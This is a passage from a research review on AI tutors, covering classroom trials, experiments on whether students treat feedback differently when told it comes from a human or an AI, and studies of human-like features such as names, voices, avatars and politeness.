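This is the opposite of Eedi's account, in which the AI asked questions and the experienced teachers rushed to correct the mistake. The tutors and set-ups differed. Li and colleagues' volunteers had just been trained to teach by questioning, whereas Eedi's tutors were busy teachers looking after several students in a lesson. Eedi also gave LearnLM the student's exact misconception and told it to ask one question at a time. GPT-4o, too, was meant to teach by questioning but resorted to explaining, perhaps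 because a simulated student is easy to lecture. So neither style is unique to humans or AI, and a developer can change an AI tutor's style by changing the model or its instructions.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The real lessons were spoken over video, transcribed automatically and then cleaned up by a language model, while the simulated lessons were never spoken. The human teachers' long turns and the children's very short ones may therefore be due as much to speech as to teaching. The student in the AI conversations was also a program, so we can't infer from its short, passive answers how a child would respond to the same explanations.

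### Advantages that don't require a persona

The clearest case of an AI improving teaching without seeming like a person is Tutor CoPilot, which students never chat with. It shows a human tutor three possible replies, which the tutor can pick, edit or regenerate. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,000 primary school students to chat with a tutor who had the program or with one who didn't. Students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to nine points more likely if their tutor was poorly rated or inexperienced.

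Every student in that experiment had a human tutor, so the program's benefit can't have come from seeming more human. It probably came from what the tutors wrote. Tutors with the program were 10 percentage points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement, as did the novices in MRBench.

An AI tutor can do better than a human tutor at asking the next good question, building on the student's own work, and staying patient after a fifth wrong answer. It can also help many students at once, which 82% of the supervising tutors in the LearnLM trial chose as its most useful feature. It can do all this without a name, an invented childhood or a claim to be a real person. LearnLM's emojis were meant to make it friendlier, but their main effect was that supervisors had to delete them.

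If human tutors add something, it is most likely that they recognize returning students. One tutor in the LearnLM trial liked to greet a student she had helped before with "Oh Sarah, it's you again". LearnLM couldn't do this because it had no record of earlier chats, though a developer could give it one. In the follow-up trial, giving the AI tutor a summary of each student's past mistakes and habits made no real difference to results. But a list of misconceptions is a poor substitute for being remembered, and the Star Maths test wouldn't measure whether a student felt welcome.

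In all these classroom experiments, a person read or chose every message before the student saw it. The 74 reports that in September 2026, Eedi began a trial in which the AI tutor writes directly to more than 15,000 students and people step in only when a conversation goes wrong.

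## What changes when students are told the tutor is human or AI?

Students in Eedi's first trial couldn't tell when an AI was drafting their tutor's messages, but students who open an AI tutor usually know what it is. To find out what that knowledge changes, researchers keep the help the same and change only whether students are told it comes from a human or an AI. Any difference in how students feel or behave should then come from what they believe about the source. Comparing real AI tutors with real human tutors can't isolate this effect, because the two also differ in what they write and how fast they reply.

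Some researchers mislead students about the source of feedback and tell them the truth afterwards. Others have students rate feedback without knowing its source, then reveal the source and have them rate it again.

### One tutor behind two labels

Vu and colleagues used the first approach for live tutoring. Their 27 students, all aged 18 or 19, were taking a first or second university programming course. Each had two text sessions of about half an hour, one with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor, and the researchers varied which came first. The students read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what each did. Their courses didn't teach this skill, so they were likely to need help.

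One of the researchers, an experienced college instructor, typed both tutors' messages. Because a person types more slowly than a chatbot, the researchers told students that the AI's replies were delayed to allow time for reflection. The tutor's script offered several wordings for each common situation and moved from vague hints to specific ones.

For the first ten students, the tutor logged in as "Human Tutor" or "AI Tutor". The tutor began to worry that knowing the label might affect the teaching, so used an account called "Tutor" for all the remaining sessions. The researchers found no clear difference in the tutor's supportive or informal language before and after the change, though a comparison of ten students with seventeen could easily miss a small difference.

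After each session, students answered questions based on self-determination theory, which holds that people are more willing to engage in an activity when it satisfies three psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own choice, which a tutor can support by letting the student pick the next problem. Competence is the feeling of mastering something. Relatedness is a sense of belonging and good relationships with other people, which here meant feeling that the tutor liked and cared about the student. Of the three, relatedness is closest to the connection that Maurya and colleagues expect a human-like tutor to create.

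| Questions about | Highest possible score | Median, "human" tutor | Median, "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for autonomy | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Relatedness | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. Running four tests makes a chance finding more likely, so Vu and colleagues divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four. None of the differences had a p-value below 0.0125.

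The label may still have had an effect. The researchers measured effect size as $r = Z/\sqrt{N}$, where $Z$ is the test statistic and $N$ is the number of students. The stricter threshold requires a $Z$ of about 2.5, so with 27 students only an effect of at least 0.48 could pass. The effect on relatedness was 0.40, which would have been significant with about 40 students. Much of the gap in relatedness came from the statements "The tutor cares about me" and "I really liked the tutor". Competence scores hardly differed, which suggests that the label didn't change how well students thought they were doing.

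The main weakness is that nobody asked the students whether they believed the labels. If some of the thirteen who found the two tutors similar thought the "human" tutor was an AI, the effect of believing the tutor was human would be larger than the one measured. Nine students also said they might be reacting to the problems they got rather than to the tutor.

### Care, pressure and small talk

In interviews after the sessions, eleven of the 27 students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. One would rather know that a person "has got my back" than have a bot simulate that support. Another objected when the "AI" typed "haha", because it wasn't actually laughing. A third wanted to get straight to the problem when the "AI" said hello, but chatted back when the "human" did. The researcher who had played the tutor also analysed these interviews, which may have biased the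 analysis, but the students' remarks fit the ratings.

Other students valued the encouragement. One liked "nice thinking" because it showed they were on the right track, and another said the AI's compliments made success feel possible. Praise can convey both information (your reasoning is sound) and regard (I'm pleased with you). The information is just as useful from a program, but the regard means little to a student who thinks nobody is there to feel it. Students may have disagreed about the AI's praise because some were listening for information and others for regard.

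Believing the tutor was human also had drawbacks. Four students found the "human" more motivating, but five felt more pressure or anxiety with it. One tried harder because they thought a person was there. Another felt free to make mistakes with the "AI" because it wouldn't judge them, and a third didn't want to overwhelm the "human" with questions. One student opened with a joke to the "human" and was frustrated when the tutor stuck to the script. They said this was easier to accept when they thought of the tutor as an AI.

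About half the students noticed no change in how they wrote. Nine said they were more sociable with the "human", using words like "awesome" and "sweet", and eight said they gave the "AI" direct, specific requests. Seven explained more to the "AI" because they expected a human to fill in the gaps, while three instead organized their thoughts before writing to the "human".

These habits make it hard to hold the help constant in a conversation. A tutor responds to what the student writes, so a student who explains more will probably get a better diagnosis, and one who is afraid to ask gets less help. The label may therefore affect students partly by changing the help they get. Experiments on feedback for finished work mostly avoid this problem, because the student doesn't write back.

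### Praise that students thought a computer wrote

In *Response to Assessment Feedback*, Lipnevich and Smith (2008) had 464 college students write an exam essay, which they could revise a week later. Some received no detailed feedback, some received comments they believed the instructor had written, and some received comments they believed a computer had generated. The researchers also varied whether students got a grade and whether they got a line of praise. Detailed comments mattered most for improvement, and the supposed source had little effect on how well students did, as Vu and colleagues note.

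Students reacted differently to praise depending on whether they thought it came from the professor or a computer. In *I really need feedback to learn*, Lipnevich and Smith (2009) followed up with 49 of the students in six focus groups. The eight who had been told their praise came from a computer called it "too generic", "dry" and "meaningless", and assumed that everyone in the class had got the same line. Students who thought the professor had praised them mostly felt encouraged. One said the professor had used her first name, so she thought he really knew her, and she wanted to do even better.

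But the praise was generic in both cases. The students who thought it came from a computer recognized this, while the student who felt known mistook a standard line for personal attention. The instructor label made the praise more motivating by giving her a false belief about it.

Students discounted some of the "computer's" advice too. In the group that also received a grade, seven of the eight felt that some suggestions didn't apply to their essay, and students tended to ignore these and blame the software. But several were relieved that a machine had done the marking. One student with a low score said they would have been "mortified" if the professor had read the essay. Some of Vu and colleagues' students felt the same relief from judgement with the "AI".

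The evidence comes from group discussions that the experimenter moderated, at a time when students pictured software that sent everyone the same sentence. Students now know that a chatbot can comment on their own work, so specific praise may lose less value than generic praise did. It still loses some, since some students found even earned praise from Vu and colleagues' "AI" artificial.

### Before and after disclosure

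Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had 457 students rate human and AI feedback in real courses, first without knowing which was which and then after being told (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, *AI or Human?*, 2024). EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024) reports that students saw no difference in quality or friendliness at first, but after learning the source, they either lowered the AI's score or raised the human's.

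The students had also guessed the source, and 274 of them (60%) got it right, against 50% expected by chance. The source was easier to identify on programming projects than on short logic proofs. Students who guessed wrong tended to rate the AI's feedback higher, while those who guessed right preferred the human's.

Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, report the same pattern for 472 students, across academic levels, genders and fields of study. The two samples probably overlap, so this paper adds detail more than independent confirmation. As Glessmer (2025) summarises it in the blog post *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026)*, the AI's feedback seemed much less genuine (authentic and sincere) once students knew its source. Before they knew, most had assumed the better feedback came from the teacher.

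When students rate the same text again after learning its source, they can guess what the researchers are interested in, and some may change their scores because they feel they should. Lower ratings also don't show that students learn less. The EPFL researchers worry that students who distrust feedback won't act on it, but in the essay experiment, students improved about as much when the comments were attributed to a computer.

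### Do students trust an AI less?

Two experiments on trust seem to contradict each other. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2024), in *Embracing LLM Feedback*, showed 169 German trainee teachers a screenshot of feedback on an argumentative text, attributed to either an educator or an LLM. Some versions included a short note about the provider. They report that participants trusted the LLM more, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. But Vu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Abendschein and colleagues in which students rated a grader labelled as human higher on competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

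The contradiction may come from the direction of a scale. In Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus' questionnaire, 1 was the positive end ("professional", "honest") and 7 the negative end, and they don't mention reversing the scores before the analysis. Without the note, the LLM averaged 3.34 for expertise and the educator 2.19. If higher scores meant more trust, the trainee teachers would have found the educator quite unprofessional. Participants who felt better about the feedback also gave its provider lower expertise scores, which would be odd if high scores were good. The results make more sense if lower scores meant more trust. Participants would then have trusted the educator more, which would agree with Abendschein and colleagues.

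In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students judged weak and strong feedback labelled as coming from either an LLM or an educator. The LLM label lowered their trust in the provider, but they still rated the strong feedback above the weak feedback under either label.

Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus measured fairness separately on a ten-point scale where higher was better, so this finding doesn't depend on the direction of the trust scale. Without a note explaining how the AI performs, participants rated feedback labelled as the educator's as fairer (8.06) than the same feedback labelled as the LLM's (7.07). With the note, the LLM's feedback scored 8.25 and the educator's stayed at 8.06, which is not a significant difference. A short explanation may therefore restore some of the perceived fairness lost when feedback is only labelled as AI-generated. However, participants judged a screenshot of someone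 else's feedback, and only 169 of the 462 who started the study finished it.

### When students don't believe the label

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, measured what people did as well as what they felt, and asked whether they had believed the label. They recruited 150 adults online for a tutorial on making graphics with code. Two submitted no code, and the other 148 had an average age of 37 and little or no programming experience. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, following the same instructions. One group waited five seconds for feedback labeled as AI, and a second waited a minute for feedback with the same label. The third group also waited a minute, but thought a human teaching assistant was reviewing their code.

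People who waited a minute for AI feedback wrote more complex programs (by 0.55 standard deviations) than those who got it at once, perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. If an experiment compared instant AI feedback with slow "human" feedback, researchers could mistake the effect of the delay for an effect of the label.

Of the 50 people told that their feedback came from a human, 23 (46%) didn't believe it. The other 27 spent about 28% longer on each part of the tutorial than people who had waited just as long for AI feedback, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. This narrowly missed significance (p = 0.013) because Morris and Maes had set a threshold of 0.01 to allow for testing five measures. The 27 people's programs weren't significantly longer or more complex. The 23 who didn't believe the feedback was human spent less time on the task than people who knew they were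 getting AI feedback (by 0.70 standard deviations) and wrote less complex code (by 0.77). Of these 23, 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups.

Morris and Maes suggest that believing in a human reviewer motivates people and that suspecting a false one puts them off. But the researchers assigned the label at random, not the belief. They asked about belief at the end, so people who had lost interest for other reasons may have been readier to say that they had doubted it. Weighting the two effects on time by the size of each group gives roughly

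$$0.54 \times 0.61 - 0.46 \times 0.70 \approx 0$$

On average, the human label didn't make people work longer. The same result would appear if the label had no effect and keener participants were more inclined to believe it. Believers and disbelievers were similar in coding experience, age and attitude to AI, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but nobody measured how hard they usually work.

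### What a rubric can't see

MRBench's raters would label "nice thinking" as encouraging whether a human or an AI had sent it, but a student's reaction also depends on which one the student believes sent it. Human raters and LLM judges can't take that belief into account if they see only the text.

Human-likeness has a similar problem. A "haha" may make a reply sound more natural to a rater, but Vu and colleagues' student found it false from an AI. Blind comparisons have the same weakness. The teachers who found the AI tutor slightly more empathetic than the human one in Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' transcripts didn't know that an AI was involved. In experiments that Vu and colleagues review, people rated identical messages as less empathetic when they thought an AI had written them, and even suspecting AI unprompted made them feel less supported.

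Nobody has measured how much the AI label weakens encouragement in a real course, and the effect may be modest. Students gave high median ratings to both tutors in Vu and colleagues' study, and the researchers conclude that AI tutors should keep their encouragement. Benchmark designers could at least tell raters whether the student will be told the tutor is human or AI, or, better, ask students who have seen the label.

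### Could hiding the source be justified?

If students mark down sound advice only because a program wrote it, hiding the source would let them judge the advice on its merits, much as blind marking hides a candidate's name. This argument is strongest for explanations and corrections, but students can judge those fairly well anyway, as the students in *Quality counts?* did.

An AI label seems to weaken most the feeling that somebody cares. The source matters here because students want to know whether anyone does, so hiding it would help only by misleading them. Teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) disagreed about whether to tell students. One would always disclose AI use. Another accepted disclosure for marking but resisted it for welcome notes and personal remarks meant to convey care, which are the messages where a student would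 be most misled. A third would tell older students but shield younger ones.

Hiding the source may not work, either. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in a writing course identified AI and human feedback every time, but elsewhere students' accuracy in telling an LLM's feedback from a human's was 51.25%, close to guessing. A school couldn't know in advance which students would disbelieve the label. If Morris and Maes are right about the disbelievers, those students would do worse than if the school had told them the truth. Concealment would also take away the freedom some students felt to make mistakes and ask questions with the "AI".

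Researchers can defend a brief deception more easily than a school can. Vu and colleagues told their students the truth at the end and offered to delete their data, but no student accepted. A school that presented an AI tutor as human for a year would have to keep up the deception or face students who had confided in the tutor while believing it was human.

Morris and Maes propose testing a label such as "AI-assisted feedback reviewed by your instructor", which might keep some of the value of a human presence without deceiving students. Nazaretsky and colleagues also recommend systems that keep a person involved. For the label to be true, the instructor would have to review the feedback. The one student interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* accepted AI-generated wording when it reflected the teacher's reading of the work, but rejected feedback that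 the teacher had pasted in without reading it.

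## Do human-like features help students learn?

In experiments with identity labels, researchers change what students believe about a tutor while trying to keep the tutor the same. Other researchers change the tutor itself, for example by giving it a voice, a face, a chatty style or good manners. Much of this work is older than today's chatbots and is about animated characters in teaching software, known as pedagogical agents.

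Most of the results come as an effect size, written $d$ or, with a small correction, $g$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score with the feature} - \text{average score without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Richard Mayer, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives an example of effect size in *What Works with Designing Effective Multimedia Instruction* (2025). Students average 10 points after a plain lesson and 12 after the same lesson with one feature added. The standard deviation is 5, so the effect size, $d$, is 0.4. The average student with the feature would score higher than about 66% of the students without it.

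An effect size is hard to interpret unless we know what the comparison group received. Some researchers compare a human-like tutor with a less human-like one, and others compare it with no tutor at all. Only the first comparison shows what the human-like features add.

### Herman the Bug and the persona effect

In *The Persona Effect*, Lester, Converse and colleagues (1997) had 100 middle-school students, about 12 years old, design plants that could survive in different environments. Their guide was Herman the Bug, a talkative cartoon insect who flew around the screen and dived into the plants. Each student got one of five versions of Herman, which looked and sounded the same but gave different help. Some explained principles, such as that small leaves catch less sunlight, and one only told students which part to choose. A muted version introduced the problems and congratulated students on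 correct choices, but gave no advice on solving them.

The students liked every version. They gave Herman an average of 4.6 out of 5 for help with mistakes. The muted Herman got 4.5 for the usefulness of its advice, the same as the version that gave the most help. Lester and colleagues used the term "persona effect" for the way a lifelike character can improve students' view of a lesson even when it does very little.

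Students answered the same 13 multiple-choice questions before and after the lesson, and their scores improved most with the three versions of the bug that explained principles. Yet they gave similar ratings to a version that taught them almost nothing and one that taught them well.

No group worked without Herman, so the experiment can't show that his presence caused either the high ratings or the gains. The evidence for an overall gain is also weak. Lester and colleagues report it as significant at the 0.05 level, but the statistic they print (F = 2.88) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

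Later researchers sometimes cited the study as evidence that lifelike characters improve learning. *The Politeness Effect* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes it that way, but adds that attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. In one later experiment a character made the material seem easier, and in another students liked a sociable character, but neither produced significant learning gains. Where characters did help, the benefit seemed to come from the voice and not the animated body. *A Systematic Review of Pedagogical Agents' Persona, Motivation, and Cognitive Load Implications* (Schroeder and Adesope) likewise concludes that learners may prefer having a character, but that its image may not be necessary for the emotional benefits.

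### Conversational wording, voices and gestures

Mayer tests features separately, which is more informative than testing them together. In one of his experiments, students heard a narrated animation about breathing. One group heard "the lungs" and "the diaphragm", and the other heard "your lungs" and "your diaphragm". The second wording helped, and Mayer calls this benefit the personalization principle.

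His explanation is that social cues prompt a social response. Students who feel that someone is talking to them try harder to make sense of what they hear, as they would in a conversation, and this effort helps them apply the material to new problems on a transfer test. Mayer and Fiorella (2021), in *Principles Based on Social Cues in Multimedia Learning*, describe the response as a sense of partnership with the instructor.

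The theory also allows for harm. Mayer divides the work a lesson demands into three parts, which together can't exceed what the student's mind can handle:

$$\text{capacity} \geq \text{extraneous} + \text{essential} + \text{generative}$$

Essential processing is the work of taking in the material. Generative processing is the extra effort of making sense of it, which social cues are supposed to increase. Extraneous processing is effort wasted on things that don't serve the lesson. A cartoon bug that skis down a mountain might make a student try harder but also waste some of that effort, so a developer can't decide from the theory alone whether to include it.

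The table gives Mayer's median effect sizes for social cues and the number of experiments that supported each one. The earlier figures come from Mayer (2014), an earlier edition of *Principles Based on Social Cues in Multimedia Learning*.

| Feature | Compared with | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | Formal wording | 0.79 (14 of 17) | 1.00 (13 of 15) |
| Human voice | Machine voice | 0.74 (5 of 6) | 0.74 (5 of 6) |
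| Human-like gestures, eye contact and movement | Fewer of these | 0.36 (11 of 11) | 0.58 (16 of 17) |
| Speaker's image on screen | No image | 0.20 (about half of 14) | Not listed |
| Positive emotion in voice, face and gesture | Negative emotion | Not listed | 0.34 (3 of 4) |

Conversational wording has the largest effect, but estimates of its size have varied. In *Principles of Multimedia Learning Based on Social Cues*, an earlier chapter, Mayer reported a median effect of 1.3, and all 10 tests were successful. The 2025 figure is based on fewer tests than the 2014 one, so he must have changed which tests he counts. A median also counts a tiny experiment as much as a large one. Still, the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

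Mayer warns that conversational wording may not help high-achieving students or work in long lessons. The second warning matters for a tutor that a student may use for a whole semester. Conversational wording may even hinder learning when the content is unpleasant. Mayer and Fiorella cite a study whose title reports an "inverted personalization effect" with aversive content. Presumably, wording such as "your lungs" makes a lesson about lung cancer less inviting.

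Large language models already write "you" and "your" without being asked, so most AI tutors probably already provide whatever benefit this wording offers. The principle doesn't support giving a tutor a name or feelings, because a phrase like "your lungs" brings the student into the lesson without making any claim about who is speaking.

The evidence on voices is old. Mayer's count hasn't changed since 2014, and his example experiment is from 2003, when synthetic speech sounded much worse than it does now. His 2025 wording of the principle refers to a "pleasant human voice", and a modern AI voice may be closer to that than to the machine voices in the experiments.

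The figure for gestures and movement rose from 0.36 to 0.58, but the two aren't directly comparable because by 2025 Mayer had widened the principle to include human instructors who draw while they explain and videos filmed from the instructor's point of view. Drawing a diagram step by step shows students where to look and in what order, and a program can do that without a body.

Mayer's example for positive emotion compares a positive instructor with a negative one, so it can't show whether an encouraging tutor teaches better than a neutral one, which is the distinction MRBench's tone criterion makes.

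For comparison, Mayer's principle of leaving out interesting but irrelevant material has a median effect size of 0.86, and his principle of adding pictures to words has one of 1.35 (Mayer, 2023, *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*). A developer choosing between giving the tutor a face and adding diagrams to the lesson should start with the diagrams.

### The politeness effect

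Wang, Johnson, Mayer and colleagues thought that researchers had paid too much attention to how a character looks and too little to how it talks to students. They used a theory of politeness by the linguists Brown and Levinson, in which everyone wants approval from others and freedom from interference. A tutor that says "You did not save your factory. Save it now." threatens both, because it criticises students and tells them what to do. A tutor that asks "Do you want to save the factory now?" gives the same advice but leaves the choice open.

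The factory was a simulation for industrial engineering students. A human tutor watched each student from another screen and chose what kind of help to give. Software then worded the message politely for one group and directly for the other. An animated character spoke the messages to both groups in a synthetic voice, so the character can't explain any difference between them.

Students with the polite tutor averaged 19.5 on the test afterwards, compared with 15.6 for those with the direct tutor (p = 0.040). The published averages and standard deviations give an effect size of about 0.7.

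This effect is large for a change of phrasing, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one elsewhere. The researchers analyzed only 37 of the 51 participants, having dropped some for extreme personality profiles and others because they could do the task without help. Dropping the most able students probably increased the effect, because politeness seemed to matter least for students who didn't need the tutor. The researchers also didn't test what students knew beforehand, and random assignment can easily leave groups of 20 and 17 unequal in prior knowledge.

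The subgroup results fit the idea that politeness matters more when students depend on the tutor. Among 28 students without an engineering background, the polite group scored 18.8 and the direct group 14.1, while the nine engineers showed little difference. Politeness helped the 13 students who said they preferred indirect help (20.4 against 13.0) but made no detectable difference to the 15 who preferred direct help. With this many small subgroups, some of the differences could be due to chance.

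The journal version of the study appeared in 2008. That year, Wang and Johnson's *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System* reported further evidence that polite feedback can affect motivation and learning. LearnLab's *McLaren Assistance Dilemma And Discovery Learning* describes a later project that compared polite and direct computer tutors. The project's working hypothesis was that students more readily accept a polite tutor as a conversational partner and therefore work harder. This applies Mayer's explanation of personalization to politeness.

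A simpler explanation may be that students benefit from making a decision. "Do you want to save the factory now?" makes the student decide, while "Save the factory now" only tells the student what to do. If that is right, an AI tutor could provide this benefit by asking questions, without seeming like a person.

### Does an on-screen character help?

*Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (2021) combines 32 results from 2,104 learners and finds that having an animated character benefits learning, with an effect size of 0.20 compared with having none. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013), which covers 43 studies and 3,088 participants, also found a small but significant benefit.

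In the 2021 analysis, more human-like characters did not help students more. Two-dimensional characters tended to help more (0.38) than three-dimensional ones (0.11), and a character's voice, motion and nonverbal communication made no clear difference. This last result conflicts somewhat with Mayer's results for voice and gesture. But Mayer's experiments change only one feature of a lesson, while a pooled analysis compares characters from different studies, which also differ in subject, length and students.

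Results for schoolchildren are more favourable. *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education* (Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer analysis by Schroeder and colleagues, which found that characters improved learning by 0.42 and motivation by 0.48, again compared with no character.

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 studies that compared one character with another. Students had clear preferences, but they didn't always learn more from the characters they preferred. For example, a character's gender and ethnicity influenced how students saw it but didn't consistently affect what they learned. Teaching strategies that work for human teachers also worked when characters used them.

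Replacing a real person with an artificial one also seems to change students' feelings more than their scores. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 447 people watched management lessons made either with a human instructor or with AI tools, including an avatar. Both groups did equally well on the test, but people liked the human instructor's videos slightly more.

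Designers sometimes draw faces on the teaching material itself, such as eyes and a mouth on a virus and the cell it attacks. Across 33 experiments, faces like these improved transfer by 0.28 standard deviations, memory for the material by 0.31 and comprehension by 0.46, compared with the same pictures without faces. These faces draw the student's eye to something the lesson is about, so the results can't support giving a tutor a face, which draws the student's eye to the tutor.

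### Chatbots with names, faces and voices

Almost all of this research predates large language models. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (2025) notes that little to no research had examined whether people's tendency to see these models as human affects educational outcomes. Its discussion of benefits relies on older studies of illustrations. Several experiments have appeared since, mostly about how students feel.

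Names, faces and friendly wording improve how students feel. *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students* (Tian and Qiu, 2026) reports four experiments with students in China. In the first, 118 students looked at the icon of a study assistant in a mock translation app. For half the students, the icon had eyes, a smile, a headset and a raised thumb. These students reported more positive emotions and a stronger sense that someone was there. Human-like wording had a similar effect, and both effects were stronger in lonelier students. Tian and Qiu didn't measure learning, and students in the first experiment only saw a picture.

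*How Embodiment Changes AI Tutoring* (2026) compares two AI tutors in real computing courses at two European universities. Both looked up answers in the course materials, but one replied in text and the other spoke through a human-like video avatar. The avatar made the tutor seem a better communication partner, though students found the audio more helpful than the video. Students used both tutors mainly for explanations and practice, and found both weak at motivating them. Few used the tutors to set goals or check their own progress. The study relied on questionnaires and 341 logged messages, so it doesn't show which tutor taught better.

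Making a chatbot resemble the student has also shown no benefit. In an experiment at Tilburg University, *User-Chatbot Similarity in Communication Style and Avatar Appearance* (2025), 88 students used a chatbot that either did or didn't imitate their writing style, and either did or didn't have an avatar they had designed to look like themselves. Neither kind of similarity had a significant effect on learning or trust. Interviews afterwards suggested that some students had trouble seeing themselves in the chatbot. With about 44 students per group in each comparison, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, so it doesn't rule out a benefit the size of Mayer's smaller effects.

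The quality of an AI tutor's answers may matter more than any of its human-like features. In two pilot studies with university students, Guo and Syed (*Designing AI Tutors*, 2026) found that response quality was central to how students saw the tutor and whether they wanted to keep using it. They say the value of human-like cues still needs to be tested in controlled studies.

A physical robot is about the most human-like form a developer can give an AI tutor. In *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*, Ackermann, Henke and colleagues (2025) had 56 students, aged about 18 on average, work with a program called Betty's Brain. All of them saw a robot tutor on the screen, and some also had the real robot beside them. The students with the real robot enjoyed the first half of the session somewhat more, but the difference was no longer significant in the second half. The physical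 robot had no significant effect on how far students got in the program or on how human-like they found the tutor.

Progress inside a program doesn't always carry over to exams, either. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), 148 undergraduates in a discrete mathematics course got access at different times to an AI system with a chatbot and a separate tool for checking their proofs. Students with earlier access did better on homework but not on exams. Heavier use of the chatbot was associated with lower exam scores. This may partly reflect who was using it, since less confident students used the chatbot more. But they also used the proof checker more, and its use wasn't associated with lower scores.

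Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns students to either a plain AI tutor or the same tutor with a name, a voice and expressed feelings, then tests them without the tutor a few weeks later. The nearest evidence from large language models comes from StudentBench, where students who typed to an AI tutor did as well as those who saw a human tutor on live video, though the two kinds of tutoring differed in more than face and voice.

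### Why the average effect of chatbots doesn't settle it

Supporters of human-like tutors can point to *Impact of educational agents on student's learning outcomes* (Xu, Cao and Wu, 2026), which pooled 52 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found moderate to substantial benefits for academic performance, creative thinking and communication skills. Motivation and attitudes to learning also improved, but the effects on engagement and interest were small and not significant. Chatbots did better than other kinds of agents.

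These results show that using a teaching program helps, but they don't isolate the effect of a chatbot's personality, because a chatbot also answers questions at any hour, gives immediate feedback and gets students to spend more time on the subject. Suppose a plain practice program raises scores by 0.45 standard deviations, and the same program with a name and a smiling avatar raises them by 0.50. A researcher who compares the version with the avatar to no program will report an effect of 0.50, although the name and avatar contributed only 0.05. The 0.42 that Schroeder and colleagues found for on-screen characters in schools is ambiguous in the same way, since a character usually comes with explanations and hints.

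The averages may also be too high. Xu and colleagues found larger effects in small studies, which is often a warning sign because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

### Do human-like features distract students?

The main objection to human-like features follows from Mayer's own theory. If a student's capacity is limited, attending to a tutor's face or jokes leaves less attention for the lesson. Mayer has good evidence that interesting but unnecessary material can distract students. In one experiment, a lesson on how viruses spread through the body included a passage on research linking frequent sex to fewer colds. People tend to learn less from lessons with such material, although they presumably enjoy it.

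Students look at and respond to human-like features. Eye-tracking studies show that on-screen characters draw their gaze away from other parts of the lesson. In *How Embodiment Changes AI Tutoring*, the avatar prompted students to ask about the character and check how human it was, which they would have little reason to do with a text tutor. This increased the share of messages unrelated to learning.

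On-screen characters may make little difference to how much mental effort a lesson takes. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners' cognitive load* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 studies that asked students how much effort a lesson took, with and without a character. On average, characters reduced the effort by 0.053 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.120 to −0.014, but the second minus sign is probably a misprint, because −0.053 is exactly halfway between −0.120 and +0.014. If so, the interval includes zero.

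Cartoon characters reduced the effort slightly (−0.122), while human-like ones (0.028) and real people (−0.014) had no significant effect. The differences between the three groups weren't significant either. So characters in general don't seem to overload students, and making the characters look more human doesn't seem to make the lesson easier.

Ackermann and colleagues' study supports the objection more directly. Students who found the robot tutor more sociable made less progress in the program (a correlation of −0.29), although they enjoyed it, if anything, slightly more. Qadir and Mumtaz attribute this to distraction and recommend fewer human-like cues when students are learning difficult technical material. Causation could also run the other way, because students who are stuck may pay more attention to the tutor and come to see it as sociable. Students' perceptions of the robot weren't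 randomly assigned, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

### Which students benefit?

In several of these experiments, the benefit depended on what students already knew. Conversational wording may not help high achievers, and politeness did little for engineers. Zhang and colleagues describe two studies in which an animated character pointed to the relevant parts of a lesson. It helped students who knew little about the subject but not those who knew more. Beginners often don't know where to look or whether the effort is worth it, and a social cue can help with both.

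But beginners also find the material harder, which leaves them less capacity for anything else. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, students under high mental load did better on multiple-choice questions with a neutral character, while those under lower load did better with an enthusiastic one. An enthusiastic tutor might suit a beginner during an easy warm-up but hinder them on the first hard problem. An AI tutor could in principle adjust its manner as the work gets harder, but it would first have to judge how hard the student finds it.

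The evidence on age is mixed. The 2013 analysis found that characters helped schoolchildren more than older students, but the 2021 analysis found no significant advantage. Faces on teaching material improved transfer in both children and adults, but improved memory only in learners under 18. Younger students tend to see robots as more human and enjoy them more, so their ratings may be a particularly poor guide to what they have learned.

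Sounding human may help a tutor teach a language, because a student practising Spanish conversation needs a partner who talks the way people do and would learn the wrong thing from unnatural replies. The student may still need help that a human-like voice can't give. Mayer notes that also showing spoken words on screen can help people learning in a second language, although it usually adds little for other learners. In Ackermann and colleagues' study, students with lower grades in German found the robot tutor more disturbing.

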